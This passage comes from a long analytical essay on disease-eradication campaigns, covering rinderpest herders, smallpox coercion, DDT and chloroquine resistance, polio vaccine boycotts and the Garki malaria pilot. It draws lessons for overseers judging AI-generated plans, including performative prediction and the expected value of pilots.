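The vaccine had to stay cold, so teams needed refrigerators, vehicles and roads. The remaining virus was in places that had none of these, among herders who moved with the seasons, and often in war zones. Around 1990, the American vet Jeffrey Mariner and his colleagues solved part of the problem by producing a version of the vaccine that lasted about a month without refrigeration, largely by improving the freeze-drying.

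Herders could now carry the vaccine themselves. Communities chose people to train as animal health workers, who walked to the cattle camps and vaccinated the animals. They knew where the herds would be, and the owners trusted them. In Ethiopia's Afar region, where government teams had struggled for years, about 20 of these workers vaccinated some 73,000 cattle, and the region's last outbreak was in 1995. In southern Sudan, during the civil war, the number of cattle vaccinated rose about tenfold between 1992 and 1993, to more than a million. Many professional vets disliked the idea of herders doing their work.

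Herders also helped find the last infections. Investigators asked them which diseases their cattle had caught, what the signs were and when each outbreak happened. Their answers were especially useful in the Somali areas of East Africa, where a mild strain killed few cattle and was easy for official vets to miss.

Mariner and colleagues later compared the herders' accounts with a mathematical model of the virus. Herders in southern Sudan remembered an outbreak every one or two years, and the model predicted one every 1.2 years. Somali herders remembered outbreaks about five years apart, and the model predicted 4.2. The team estimated the R0 at 4.4 in southern Sudan, so about 77% of cattle there had to be immune to stop the virus. The mild strain was much harder to find than the severe one, but its R0 was only between 1.2 and 1.9, so immunity in about half the cattle would have been enough.

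The last confirmed case was in a wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001, and the world declared rinderpest eradicated ten years later.

The vaccine and the vaccinators changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. India got rid of rinderpest in the 1990s mainly with government vets and the older vaccine, which suggests that herders' knowledge wasn't necessary everywhere. But a virus that survives in one remote area can return to all the others, and in remote areas the new vaccine would have been of little use without someone who could find the cattle.

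### When local people are wrong, or hide the truth

Local practice can also spread a disease. In Afghanistan and Ethiopia, traditional practitioners protected people from smallpox by scratching material from a patient's sores into their skin. This usually caused a mild illness and then lifelong immunity, so families had good reason to want it. But people treated this way could give ordinary smallpox to others, and the practitioners sometimes started outbreaks. They were right that the procedure protected the people they treated, but would rarely have seen those infected in the next village.

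In other cases officials know the truth and hide it. Smallpox returned to Iran in 1970, and the government did not report it. The disease spread to Iraq, where a Yugoslav pilgrim caught it and took it home in 1972. In Yugoslavia 175 people fell ill, and 35 of them died. A planner who relied on the health ministry for local knowledge would have been misled. Smallpox searchers in other countries avoided this problem by asking schoolchildren, who had no reputation to protect.

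The economist Paul Seabright suggested in a 1999 review, quoted in *The Aestheticising Vice by Paul Seabright*, that Scott's argument may also appeal to people because they enjoy stories in which a peasant outwits a professor. He described a couple with no experience of making wine who followed the advice of two professors, against the received wisdom that great wine depends on a tradition that cannot be transferred. Their vineyard in southern France was a great success. This is only one vineyard, and although the couple didn't need the tradition, the professors did use facts about the place, since their confidence rested partly on its climate.

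Local people deserve the most trust about things they see often and have no reason to hide, such as which cows are sick, and less trust about effects that appear far away or years later. An official whose career depends on reporting no cases is a poor source even about his own district.

### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

A language model can read the original reports, whereas Hayek assumed that a central authority would have to work from statistics. If 10,000 village health workers each sent a paragraph every week in their own words, an AI system could read them all in minutes and reply to each worker with a question. No office in Geneva in 1960 could have read that many reports.

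Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will therefore move decisions towards the centre. AI can turn more of what local people know into data, and it lets a headquarters process far more data at once. They set this out in a model of a firm with a headquarters and *N* local managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of only *K*. Central control is certain to be more efficient if

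λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that effort's value that remains if the manager works without headquarters. Suppose there are 50 districts and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of ten districts, λ must be about 6 to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 50, λ only has to be 1.2.

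That result depends on the local manager being able to pass on what they know. If they can't, the same model favours local control. The model is about who owns a firm's assets, so it applies only loosely to a health ministry, but it does distinguish how much information a planner can process from how much the planner can get, which are easy to confuse.

Most of the paper's examples come from businesses that already record the information they need. Walmart's headquarters can know what customers in a distant town like because its tills record every purchase. Nobody in 1955 had a comparable record of where mosquitoes rested. More computing power would not have supplied that record, though an AI system might have requested one.

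Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* adds that any dataset reflects somebody's earlier decision about what to record. In the yellow fever campaign, planners had classed the dry interior of Pernambuco as a place where the disease could not spread, so a system trained on their records would probably have repeated the mistake. The essay also argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. Nobody knew that containment would stop an outbreak in eastern Nigeria until Foege ran short of vaccine and tried it.

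The essay is less convincing when it treats human judgment as something AI can never learn. It concedes that cars now drive themselves, though the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no theory could replace a driver's skill. A model trained on enough video of cattle might well learn to spot a sick animal. But someone would still have to film the cattle, and the last cases of rinderpest were in places with almost nobody to do it.

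AI could also move decisions from headquarters to local people. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy, and that AI could give it to local people. A district malaria officer could then model the local mosquitoes without waiting for headquarters in Geneva. This seems at least as plausible as AI centralizing decisions, and it would suit a campaign where conditions vary a lot from place to place. But infections cross borders, so districts would still have to agree on timing and on standards such as vaccine quality.

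Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that AI should be distributed and shaped by the people who use it. The company sells models that customers can adapt, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The paper's comparison with mathematics is still useful. A mathematical problem has no hidden local facts, so success in mathematics is poor evidence that an AI system has the relevant facts about a district.

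Local control also brings less variety if everyone consults the same system. Acemoglu (2023) worried that much of humanity might get its information from one model. If 20 national programmes all ask that model what to try and get the same answer, the chance that at least one finds a better method falls from 88% to 10%.

### How well AI systems know poorly documented places

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that language models have been poor at learning facts that appear rarely in their training data. WorldBench, a 2024 test of 20 models on national statistics, found error rates about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. On IrokoBench, a set of tests published in 2025, models did much worse in 17 African languages than in English or French.

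The models in both tests are now old, and current systems are much better and can look up a national statistic instead of relying on training data. But these tests cover only what somebody has written down, so a system could get a perfect score and still be unable to identify which ponds in a district dry up in March.

Before it approves a plan, a committee can test what the AI system knows about the districts involved. It can ask health workers, herders or farmers in several districts to write 50 short questions each about their own area, and have people from different occupations check the answers. The AI system then answers the questions and states its confidence in each answer. If it answers "I don't know" to most of them, that is a good sign, because the plan can include time to find out. If it gets only 20 of the 50 right but is confident about all of them, the committee should expect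 the plan to contain similar mistakes about those districts.

The committee should also ask which decisions the plan leaves to the people who carry it out. A useful answer would be, for example, that a district team may, without asking permission, change the vaccination dates, choose its own vaccinators and add drainage to spraying, but may not lower the vaccine's quality standard or stop reporting cases. If local teams can't change anything, the system that wrote the plan needs to know every district well enough to make those decisions itself.

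## Resistance from the target and from people

An AI system's information about every district could be perfect when a campaign begins and badly wrong two years later, because the campaign changes the districts. Resistance is any change in the target, or in people's behaviour, that a campaign provokes and that weakens the campaign. Insects and microbes can change genetically so that a poison or drug no longer kills them. Insects can also avoid the poison, for example by leaving a house before resting on a treated wall. People can refuse to take part, or hide from the workers who come to their door.

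A planner needs to know which kind of resistance is occurring because the remedies differ. A new insecticide may kill genetically resistant mosquitoes, but it won't help if the mosquitoes don't land on the sprayed walls or if the family has locked the sprayers out.

### How quickly an insecticide can stop working

Suppose one mosquito in a million carries a gene that fully protects it from DDT, and spraying halves the survival of the others in each generation. The ratio of resistant to susceptible mosquitoes then doubles every generation. Twenty doublings multiply the ratio by about a million, so after 20 generations about half of the mosquitoes are resistant.

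Nobody would notice the resistance for most of that time, because fewer than 1 in 100 mosquitoes would be resistant after 13 generations. Ten generations later, 89 in 100 would be.

If half of the mosquitoes never come into contact with the insecticide, the susceptible ones survive at 75% of the normal rate on average. The ratio of resistant to susceptible mosquitoes then grows by only a third in each generation, and half the population is resistant after 48 generations. The table shows some variations.

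| Conditions | Generations until half are resistant | Years, at ten generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying halves survival, no mosquito escapes it | 20 | 2 |
| Spraying cuts survival by 90%, no mosquito escapes it | 6 | 0.6 |
| Spraying halves survival, half of the mosquitoes escape it | 48 | 4.8 |
| No mosquito escapes, but resistance costs a quarter of a mosquito's offspring | 34 | 3.4 |
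| Half escape, and resistance has the same cost | Never | Never |

In this very simple model, a single gene is enough for resistance and each mosquito has one copy of each gene (it is haploid). Real mosquitoes have two copies, and if both must be the resistant version for a mosquito to be resistant, a rare version spreads far more slowly, because hardly any mosquito has two. The figures of 20 and 48 generations also apply only if resistance doesn't reduce a mosquito's survival or reproduction.

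Resistance sometimes puts the organisms that have it at a disadvantage, and then the resistance can disappear. Plowe reports in *The evolution of drug-resistant malaria* that chloroquine-resistant malaria parasites had vanished from southern Malawi eight years after the country replaced chloroquine with another drug. Parasites that chloroquine could still kill apparently did better than resistant ones once nobody was using it.

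The malaria campaign was planned to last about eight years, including up to five years of spraying. At ten mosquito generations a year, resistance would reach 50% in two to five years, before spraying was due to end. In a cooler country with five generations a year, it would take four to almost ten years. A planner using this model would have known that resistance might well arrive before the campaign ended, but could not have been sure that it would.

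Resistance can do damage well before it reaches half. In the earlier spraying example, the campaign failed if 3% of mosquitoes avoided the walls, and mosquitoes that survive the insecticide have the same effect. If every mosquito is exposed to the spray, resistance reaches 3% after 15 generations. Leaving many mosquitoes unsprayed would slow this down, which can be acceptable when the goal is only to control malaria, but an eradication campaign would then fail from the start. Eradication requires treating nearly everything, which also breeds resistance fastest.

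### DDT, sprayed walls and chloroquine

People began using DDT against mosquitoes in 1946, according to *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control*. Resistance appeared in Greece in 1951, four years before WHO's programme began. Those five years span perhaps 25 to 50 mosquito generations, which fits the example, though the match may be a coincidence.

Much of the spraying was outside the campaign's control. Farmers used DDT on their crops, and many malaria mosquitoes breed in fields, so the farmers unintentionally selected for resistance. More than 50 species of *Anopheles*, the group that carries malaria, have since shown some resistance. One of the mutations responsible also protects mosquitoes against pyrethroids, the other main group of insecticides at the time of the review, so DDT resistance was emerging even in countries that had never used DDT. The University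 of Glasgow's *Historical insecticide use linked to new resistant mutation in nearby mosquitoes* (2024) reports the first mutation of this type in *Anopheles funestus*, a major carrier of malaria in eastern and southern Africa.

In southern Mexico the problem was different. De Zulueta and Garrett-Jones's *An Investigation of the Persistence of Malaria Transmission in Mexico* describes a coastal area of Oaxaca in 1962, after five years of thorough spraying. About 1.3% of its 29,216 inhabitants still had malaria each year, counting relapses, and the rate was rising. That was 26 times the threshold at which WHO's managers thought a country could stop routine spraying. DDT still killed the mosquitoes when they got enough of it, but it also irritated them, so they bit someone in the house and left soon afterwards, and few died in the next 24 hours.

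It isn't clear how much of this behaviour was new. Martinez-Palacios and Zulueta (1964), in *Ethological Changes in Anopheles pseudopunctipennis in Mexico After Prolonged Use of DDT*, reported that one of the two species had changed its behaviour after years of spraying. But *Host selection patterns of Anopheles pseudopunctipennis under insecticide spraying situations* (1993) found that far fewer outdoor-resting mosquitoes of that species contained human blood after houses were sprayed, and attributed this to DDT's irritant and repellent effect. Mosquitoes might well have reacted this way from the first day of the campaign, in which case a few weeks of fieldwork could have revealed the problem before anyone sprayed the whole country. If the behaviour evolved, only repeated checks during the campaign would have caught it. The repellent effect also gave people some protection. In Oaxaca, 2.5%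 of blood tests were positive when the DDT was less than three months old, and 3.5% when it was older.

Malaria parasites can become resistant to drugs even faster than mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides. Plowe describes how David Clyde gave a Tanzanian village monthly doses of the malaria drug pyrimethamine in the 1950s. The drug cured every infection at first, but the third dose failed to clear 8% of infections, and by the fifth month 37% survived treatment. Eight years later, Clyde could still detect resistance up to 150 miles away.

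Chloroquine lasted longer, because a parasite needs several mutations together to survive it. Resistance seems to have arisen only a handful of times and then spread. It took ten years to cross Thailand from the Cambodian border, and it appeared in East Africa in 1978. A country could use chloroquine carefully and still import resistant parasites from somewhere that didn't. Brazil, for example, put chloroquine in table salt in several states from 1952. *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil* says that this probably gave many people doses too low to work and helped resistance develop.

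In the late 1950s, doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported that chloroquine was failing, and researchers confirmed resistance in 1960. Nájera and colleagues say that the campaign gave this too little weight because it still expected to stop transmission by spraying. This was consistent with the plan, which hardly relied on drugs. But once spraying failed, countries needed chloroquine for treatment. Most of sub-Saharan Africa kept it as the standard treatment until the early 2000s, after two decades of resistance there. *Longitudinal study assessing the return of chloroquine susceptibility of Plasmodium falciparum* attributes a significant rise in deaths among young children to this continued use.

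Resistance probably wasn't the main reason malaria came back. In a review of 75 resurgences cited by Baird (2019) in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history*, resistance to insecticides or drugs directly caused 24, while weakened control programmes, mostly short of money, contributed to 68. At least 17 must have involved both, and the causes are hard to separate because a sponsor is more likely to stop paying for a tool that has begun to fail. Baird mainly criticises WHO for having no "Plan B" in case DDT and chloroquine failed. India had fewer than 50,000 cases in 1961 and 6.5 million in 1976.

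### Why smallpox never became resistant to its vaccine

Smallpox vaccine was more than 150 years old when the campaign began, and no strain had ever appeared that could spread between vaccinated people. Drugs have a much worse record. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, note that most samples of one common bacterium in British hospitals were resistant to penicillin within six years of the drug's introduction.

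Kennedy and Read give two reasons for the difference. A vaccine acts before the microbe has multiplied, while a patient takes a drug after falling ill. The immunity a vaccine produces also attacks the microbe in many places at once, while a drug usually has one target.

Suppose one microbe in a million can survive a given drug. A patient who is already ill with ten billion microbes has about 10,000 that will survive. If the immune system attacks just as effectively when there are only 1,000 microbes, about one infection in a thousand will include a survivor. If a second, independent attack is equally effective, only one microbe in a trillion survives both, and the patient with ten billion microbes has about a 1% chance of carrying even one.

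Smallpox also circulated for many centuries without evolving the ability to regularly reinfect people who had survived it. Survivors were usually immune afterwards, and the vaccine produced a similar immunity.

Pathogens sometimes evolve resistance to vaccines. The vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness, but vaccinated birds could still catch the virus, which multiplied in them and spread to others. Two generations of these vaccines lost much of their effect. In farmed fish, a single mutation let one bacterium evade a vaccine that targeted it in several ways.

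An overseer doesn't have to be a biologist to ask whether the tool stops transmission or only its effects, and how many changes the target would need in order to survive. DDT was vulnerable to resistance because a single mutation can protect a mosquito from it.

Planners can also look for resistance before a campaign begins. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, Kennedy and Read (2020) proposed using samples already being collected in the vaccine trials to estimate how likely each vaccine was to lose its effect. Clyde's village trial had already done something similar for pyrimethamine in five months.

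### Forced vaccination in South Asia

Some people resisted smallpox vaccination, although the virus did not resist the vaccine. In July 1974 the minister Karan Singh told the Indian parliament that the country had recorded 146,034 cases and 23,095 deaths since January, compared with 88,069 cases in the whole of 1973. In the debate, *Small-pox Epidemic* (1974), he blamed a backlog of unvaccinated people and "lingering superstition" against vaccination, and said that more intensive searching was also finding more cases. The state of Bihar had 65% of the cases.

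Bhakti Dastane, a young doctor in Bihar, won over one hostile family by spending several days with them before she mentioned smallpox again. In Patna, where people ran away from the vaccinators, she put two uniformed police officers at the end of the road. Steve Jones, an American doctor handling more than a hundred outbreaks at once, held a woman's arm and vaccinated her against her will, and villagers knocked him to the ground. Both doctors told KFF Health News' *Zero Pox!* (2023) that they regretted what they had done. In Bangladesh, vaccinators chased people who fled and broke down locked doors.

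*The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* says that force was the exception. But WHO staff planned forcible vaccination with politicians, the police and the army, so overexcited young doctors were not solely responsible for it. The historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya told KFF Health News that Indian police or paramilitaries surrounded villages of the Adivasi, India's indigenous people, while vaccinators went in, pulled people out of hiding and sat on them. *Considering the “public” in public health* (Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras, 2017) argues that the campaign stripped people of their human rights.

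The planners defended the coercion on grounds of urgency. Singh's figures come to about 118 deaths a day, and an unvaccinated person could infect others who had not chosen the risk. *Coercion and Its Discontents*, which is about vaccination mandates in general, adds that compulsion works quickly, while building trust takes much longer and needs constant effort. India had its last case within a year of the minister's speech.

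Stanley Music, an American epidemiologist responsible for a quarter of Bangladesh, said in 2008 that he would change nothing. In *The Reminiscences of Stanley I. Music, DTPH, MD*, he also said that he had been an "imperialistic dictator" and had to learn to work differently afterwards.

The smallpox campaign could probably have succeeded without force, but force may have saved lives by ending outbreaks sooner. In the earlier example of surveillance-containment, each case would have led to two more, but teams prevented 60% of those infections, which left 0.8 new cases per case. If one in ten of the people they tried to protect had refused, and the refusals were evenly spread, the teams would have prevented 54%, which would have left 0.92. The outbreak would still have died out, but 100 cases would have taken about 55 rounds of infection to fall to one, instead of 21. At 12 days a round, that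 is more than a year longer.

This calculation overstates the case for persuasion if the people who refuse live close together, as they did in some Adivasi villages. It also overstates the case for force, because it leaves out people who hide their sick relatives from vaccinators they fear. Bhattacharya thinks that force usually does more harm than good for reasons like this, and that any health goal can be reached without it, given time and money. The second claim seems too strong, because the campaign was short of both. But patient persuasion sometimes worked quickly. Dastane persuaded the family in three or four days, and their neighbours were then easier to persuade.

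### Refusal in Nigeria and Pakistan

In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria stopped giving children the oral polio vaccine. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) counts five states, while *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) counts three. Kano state started the boycott and continued it longest, for about a year. Polio cases in Nigeria rose from 355 in 2003 to 782 in 2004, and the virus spread from there to some 20 countries.

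Rumours spread that the vaccine contained HIV or substances that caused cancer or made girls infertile. None of this was true, but people had reasons to be suspicious. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer had tested a new antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic, and families later blamed the drug for deaths and disabilities. In the 1980s the government had also introduced a policy of no more than four children per woman. And only 8% of people in the north used the health service in 2003, compared with 64% in the south.

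In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops called for a boycott of the polio vaccine, also because they thought it contained substances that reduced fertility, but the boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio* attributes the different outcomes to the two countries' different backgrounds. Two cases can't prove this, but they suggest that the content of a rumour is a poor guide to how far it will spread.

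In Pakistan, suspicion of vaccination campaigns was partly correct. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad to try to get DNA from the people in Osama bin Laden's house. The Pakistani public learned of this in July. The Taliban used it in anti-vaccine propaganda, and in 2012 militant commanders banned polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared districts and age groups and estimated that vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of local support for Islamist parties.

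Polio cases in Pakistan fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 93 in 2013 and 306 in 2014. Fighting also kept vaccinators out of some areas, so the CIA's fake vaccination drive can't explain the whole increase. In 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

Each of these refusals had causes beyond the vaccine itself. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* reports that Indian villagers who avoided smallpox vaccinators had also encountered a coercive family planning campaign. A plan based on a survey of opinions about polio vaccine would have missed Pfizer's trial in Kano. The people running Pakistan's polio programme could not have known about the CIA's operation, but they could have asked what would happen if parents stopped trusting the programme's workers for any reason.

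### When people respond to a prediction

People, unlike mosquitoes, can read a plan and may respond before it starts. This is a particular problem for AI systems that make predictions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they change the outcomes they are about.

Suppose a district would have 100 measles cases a year without intervention. An AI system forecasts cases each year, and the health ministry sends more vaccinators when the forecast is higher, which prevents one case for every two forecast. In the first year the system forecasts 100 cases, the ministry sends vaccinators, and there are 50 cases. The system uses that result to forecast 50 for the next year, so the ministry sends fewer vaccinators and there are 75 cases. After several years the forecast settles at 67 and matches the actual number of cases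 every year from then on.

By then the AI system is perfectly accurate, but the district has 17 more cases a year than in the first year, when the forecast was wrong by half. An overseer who looked only at the system's forecasting record would conclude it was improving. If every forecast case prevented more than one real case, the forecasts would swing more widely each year instead of settling.

People also change their behaviour to get a better prediction. Colombia used a poverty score, based on a survey of how households lived, to decide who qualified for benefits such as subsidised health insurance. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that a sharp break appeared in the scores after local officials received the formula, with many more households just below the cut-off than just above it. The break was larger where mayoral elections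 were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading scores for votes. A model trained on the later scores would have placed too many households below the cut-off.

The smallpox campaign had the same problem with its own staff. Music needed guards for infected villages in Bangladesh during a famine, but headquarters had fixed their pay at a rate too low to live on. He and a colleague invented villages, outbreaks and workers, claimed wages for the invented workers and divided the money among the real guards. This probably helped to stop smallpox, but an AI system working from those records would have counted outbreaks that never happened.

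The response to a prediction can also be very small. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined a system that warned schools in Wisconsin which pupils were likely to drop out. They found that it may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. An overseer can't assume that people will undermine a policy, or that they will respond to it at all, so the plan should include an estimate of their response.

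### A forecast of the response and a second tool

Before approving a sweeping plan, an overseer should ask for a written forecast of how the target and the people affected will respond. The forecast should be specific enough to be proven wrong, which "resistance is possible" is not. For a spraying campaign, a useful forecast would be that after two years, fewer than 1% of mosquitoes from 20 named places will survive a standard dose, at least 97% will still rest on treated walls, and no more than 5% of households in any district will refuse entry.

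AI systems could be good at anticipating some kinds of resistance. How many families in a district will refuse vaccination next month is a short-term question with a clear answer, and the best AI forecasters do as well as professionals on such questions. The overseer can also give the plan to a fresh session of an AI system and ask it to play a mayor or a farmer who wants the benefits without doing what the plan intends. If it finds an easy way in ten minutes, real mayors and farmers will probably find it too. The system is less likely to know about something like the Pfizer trial unless somebody asks families what happened the last time health workers came.

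An overseer should also require a second tool, already tested and familiar to the people who would use it, in case the main one stops working. It has to work by a different mechanism, because mosquitoes that survive DDT may also survive pyrethroids. Jamet, in *Introduction to Vector Control, Insecticides and Insecticide Resistance*, recommends having a plan for managing resistance when a new insecticide is first used, because insects have quickly become resistant to earlier ones.

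WHO could have met this requirement in 1955 with methods that it was abandoning. Baird cites a review that found that draining, flushing and other changes to the environment had reduced malaria by an average of 88% where people used them. In Java, the malariologist Raden Soesilo had rice farmers flush their paddies when the water contained the most larvae. The share of people with an enlarged spleen, a sign of repeated malaria, fell from about 90% to under 5% within a decade. These methods needed detailed study of each place, so they could not have replaced DDT everywhere, but they would have given many countries another way to control malaria when DDT failed.

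It may be better to use both tools from the start. If one mosquito in a million can survive each of two insecticides, only one in a trillion can survive both, so resistance to the combination might take much longer to appear. Doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. But if the combination fails, there is nothing left to use, and the combination works poorly if the target is already resistant to one of the two tools. An overseer could reasonably accept either arrangement, but should not accept a plan with only one tool and no reserve.

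A backup plan for refusal is usually another way of gaining consent. Kano resumed polio vaccination in 2004 after its leaders agreed to use the same kind of vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country whose manufacturer they trusted. If the polio programme had asked people in Kano which second supplier they would trust, and arranged it in advance, it might have shortened the boycott by months.

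## Pilots, staged rollout and acting everywhere at once

A forecast of how mosquitoes or parents will respond to a plan may be wrong, and the most direct way to check it is to try the plan somewhere. A pilot is a limited trial whose result can still change the decision. A staged rollout expands a programme in steps, each of which depends on the results of the one before. In a synchronized rollout, everyone makes the same change at once.

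Under these definitions, a trial that begins after the decision is final isn't a pilot, even if people call it one, because it can't change the decision however careful it is. A programme also isn't a staged rollout if it moves to its second region on a fixed date regardless of what happened in the first.

### Trials in favourable places

The malaria programme did have field trials, which showed in many countries in the late 1940s and early 1950s that DDT could stop transmission. But Nájera and colleagues think the planners extrapolated far too much from these successes, which covered a very limited variety of conditions. According to *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication*, the early programmes were also lucky that resistant mosquitoes and parasites were still rare.

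The planners had a problem of external validity, which is how well a result from one place holds in another. A successful trial in Greece was good evidence about Greece and fairly good evidence about places with similar mosquitoes and seasons, but weak evidence about Nigeria.

In 1950 a malaria conference in Kampala recommended using modern methods as soon as possible, "without awaiting the outcome of further experiments". African governments and WHO still tested spraying in more than 20 pilot projects in Africa in the mid-1950s and early 1960s. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) summarizes the results. Malaria disappeared from the islands of Mauritius and Réunion, and spraying worked well in tropical forest and highland savanna but badly in lowland savanna. Around Bobo-Dioulasso, in what is now Burkina Faso, infection rates in 1953–1958 were much the same in sprayed and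 unsprayed areas.

These projects affected one decision. WHO had left tropical Africa out of the campaign at the start, and *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* says that the pilot results persuaded it not to extend the campaign to most of the continent. That probably saved a lot of money. But WHO still aimed for worldwide eradication, which was impossible if the method didn't work in the places with the most malaria. *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* notes that the programme had no provision for evaluating or updating its design, so nobody was responsible for drawing that conclusion.

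The pilots also failed to show why spraying had worked badly. Researchers suspected that DDT irritated the mosquitoes, or that sprayers had missed too many houses, but they hadn't measured enough to know. Each explanation left some hope that a better-run campaign would succeed.

### The Garki project

In 1969, the year the World Health Assembly accepted control as the aim in many countries, WHO and the Nigerian government began a much more thorough trial in Garki, a district of dry savanna in northern Nigeria. Their advisers wanted a place where nobody had yet stopped transmission, because they reasoned that methods that worked in the savanna would probably work elsewhere.

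The team spent 18 months measuring mosquitoes and infections before it treated anyone. From April 1972 to October 1973 it used a different treatment in each of three areas and left other villages untreated for comparison. To make the comparison fair, it ranked eight clusters of villages by their number of mosquitoes. It then assigned each treatment group and the untreated group one cluster from the top four and one from the bottom four.

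| Treatment | Villages | People | Share of people with the main malaria parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying alone | 104 | 32,828 | About 25% lower than expected without spraying |
| Spraying, and drugs for everyone every ten weeks | 54 | 14,129 | 2% to 28%, depending on the season |
| Spraying, and drugs every two weeks in the wet season | 6 | 1,810 | 1% to 5% |

The sprayers used propoxur, probably the most effective insecticide available, and worked under stricter supervision than an ordinary programme could afford. This was deliberate, because if the best possible version of the method failed, a cheaper one would almost certainly fail too.

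None of the three treatments stopped transmission for long. Spraying reduced vectorial capacity, the measure of transmission in Macdonald's model, by about 90%. But before spraying, vectorial capacity had been about a thousand times the critical level, the minimum malaria needs to persist, so it was still about a hundred times too high afterward. *Introduction*, a later paper on sterilizing African mosquitoes, gives a lower estimate of up to 200 times the critical level. A 90% reduction from 200 times would still have left it 20 times too high, so malaria would have persisted.

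The main reason was that many of the mosquitoes rested outdoors. The insecticide worked, and the sprayers had reached nearly every building. Unlike the earlier pilots, Garki therefore provided an explanation that people elsewhere could check.

When the treatments ended, infections in the most heavily treated villages rose for a time above their original level, because people had lost some of their immunity. The team had planned for this and gave the children chloroquine, and found no matching rise in fevers. In some other African trials, according to *Global malaria eradication and the importance of Plasmodium falciparum epidemiology in Africa*, illness and death returned quickly, with worse consequences than before. A pilot can harm the people who take part, so its plan should include protection for them after it ends.

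Garki came too late to shape the eradication campaign, and its own researchers described it as research rather than a pilot. WHO could have run a simpler trial of this kind with DDT in the early 1950s, and it would not have needed Garki's seven years. In the first wet season of spraying in Garki, infections were only 15% below the expected level, so the poor result was visible within months. Most of the project's time went on preparation, explanation and looking after the villages.

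### Carrying a result from one place to another

Molineaux and Gramiccia argue that their results hold for the whole Sudan savanna, a dry belt that runs across Africa. The same mosquitoes live throughout it, the climate is similar, and earlier trials there had produced similar results. They are less sure about the wetter savanna to the south.

In a trial in Kisumu, Kenya, spraying with another insecticide reduced transmission by the same group of mosquitoes far more than spraying did in Garki. Molineaux and Gramiccia think this was mostly because the mosquitoes in Kisumu rested indoors more often. It would have been wrong to conclude from Garki that spraying fails throughout Africa, but it probably does fail where mosquitoes bite people very often and many of them rest outdoors. A district could find out in a few weeks whether it had these conditions.

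A failure in a hard place doesn't prove a plan will fail everywhere. If WHO had tested DDT only in Garki and then given up, it would have missed the permanent gains in southern Europe and elsewhere. So a plan that is supposed to work everywhere should be tested where it is most likely to fail, but the committee should apply a failure there only to places that share its cause. Results also go out of date. People have often read Garki as proof that elimination was out of reach, but *Setting the scene and generating evidence for malaria elimination in Southern Mozambique* argues that newer tools may make elimination possible where transmission is low.

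### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of gaining 100 units (lives or money, for example) and a 40% chance of losing 150. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0 on average, the same as refusing the plan.

A pilot delays the plan, which cuts the gain to 95. Suppose 90% of good plans and 20% of bad plans pass the pilot. Good plans that pass then add 0.6 × 0.9 × 95 = 51.3 to the expected value, and bad plans that pass subtract 0.4 × 0.2 × 150 = 12. The expected value is 39.3, so the committee should be willing to pay up to that much for the pilot.

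If the committee runs the pilot in an easy place, bad plans usually pass too. Suppose it catches only 20% of them. The expected loss from bad plans rises to 0.4 × 0.8 × 150 = 48, and the expected value falls to 3.3. The delay is the same, but the pilot is worth only a twelfth as much. A pass in the easy place also raises the chance that the plan is good only from 60% to 63%, while a pass in the hard place raises it to 87%.

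The next table repeats the calculation for the 25% base rate of eradication campaigns and for the 95% that the imaginary AI system gave its plan.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act now | Pilot in an easy place | Pilot in a hard place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −87.5 | −68.6 | −1.1 |
| 60% | 0 | 3.3 | 39.3 |
| 95% | 87.5 | 75.2 | 79.7 |

Running a pilot in a hard place loses the committee about 8 if the AI system's 95% estimate is correct, but not running one loses it 39 if the true chance is 60%. A committee that doesn't know which figure to believe should run the pilot. If the true chance is 25%, refusing the plan is slightly better than even the good pilot, though a small improvement in the pilot would reverse that.

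The example overstates the case for piloting in hard places in one respect, since a plan that would work in most of the world might fail in the worst district. If good plans passed there only 60% of the time, the pilot would be worth 22.2, still much better than 3.3. If a plan fails there, the committee can also recover some of the loss by approving it only for easier regions.

### The polio vaccine switch of 2016

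Some plans seem to rule out a pilot because a partial change would be dangerous. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched from one polio vaccine to another, nearly all of them within two weeks.

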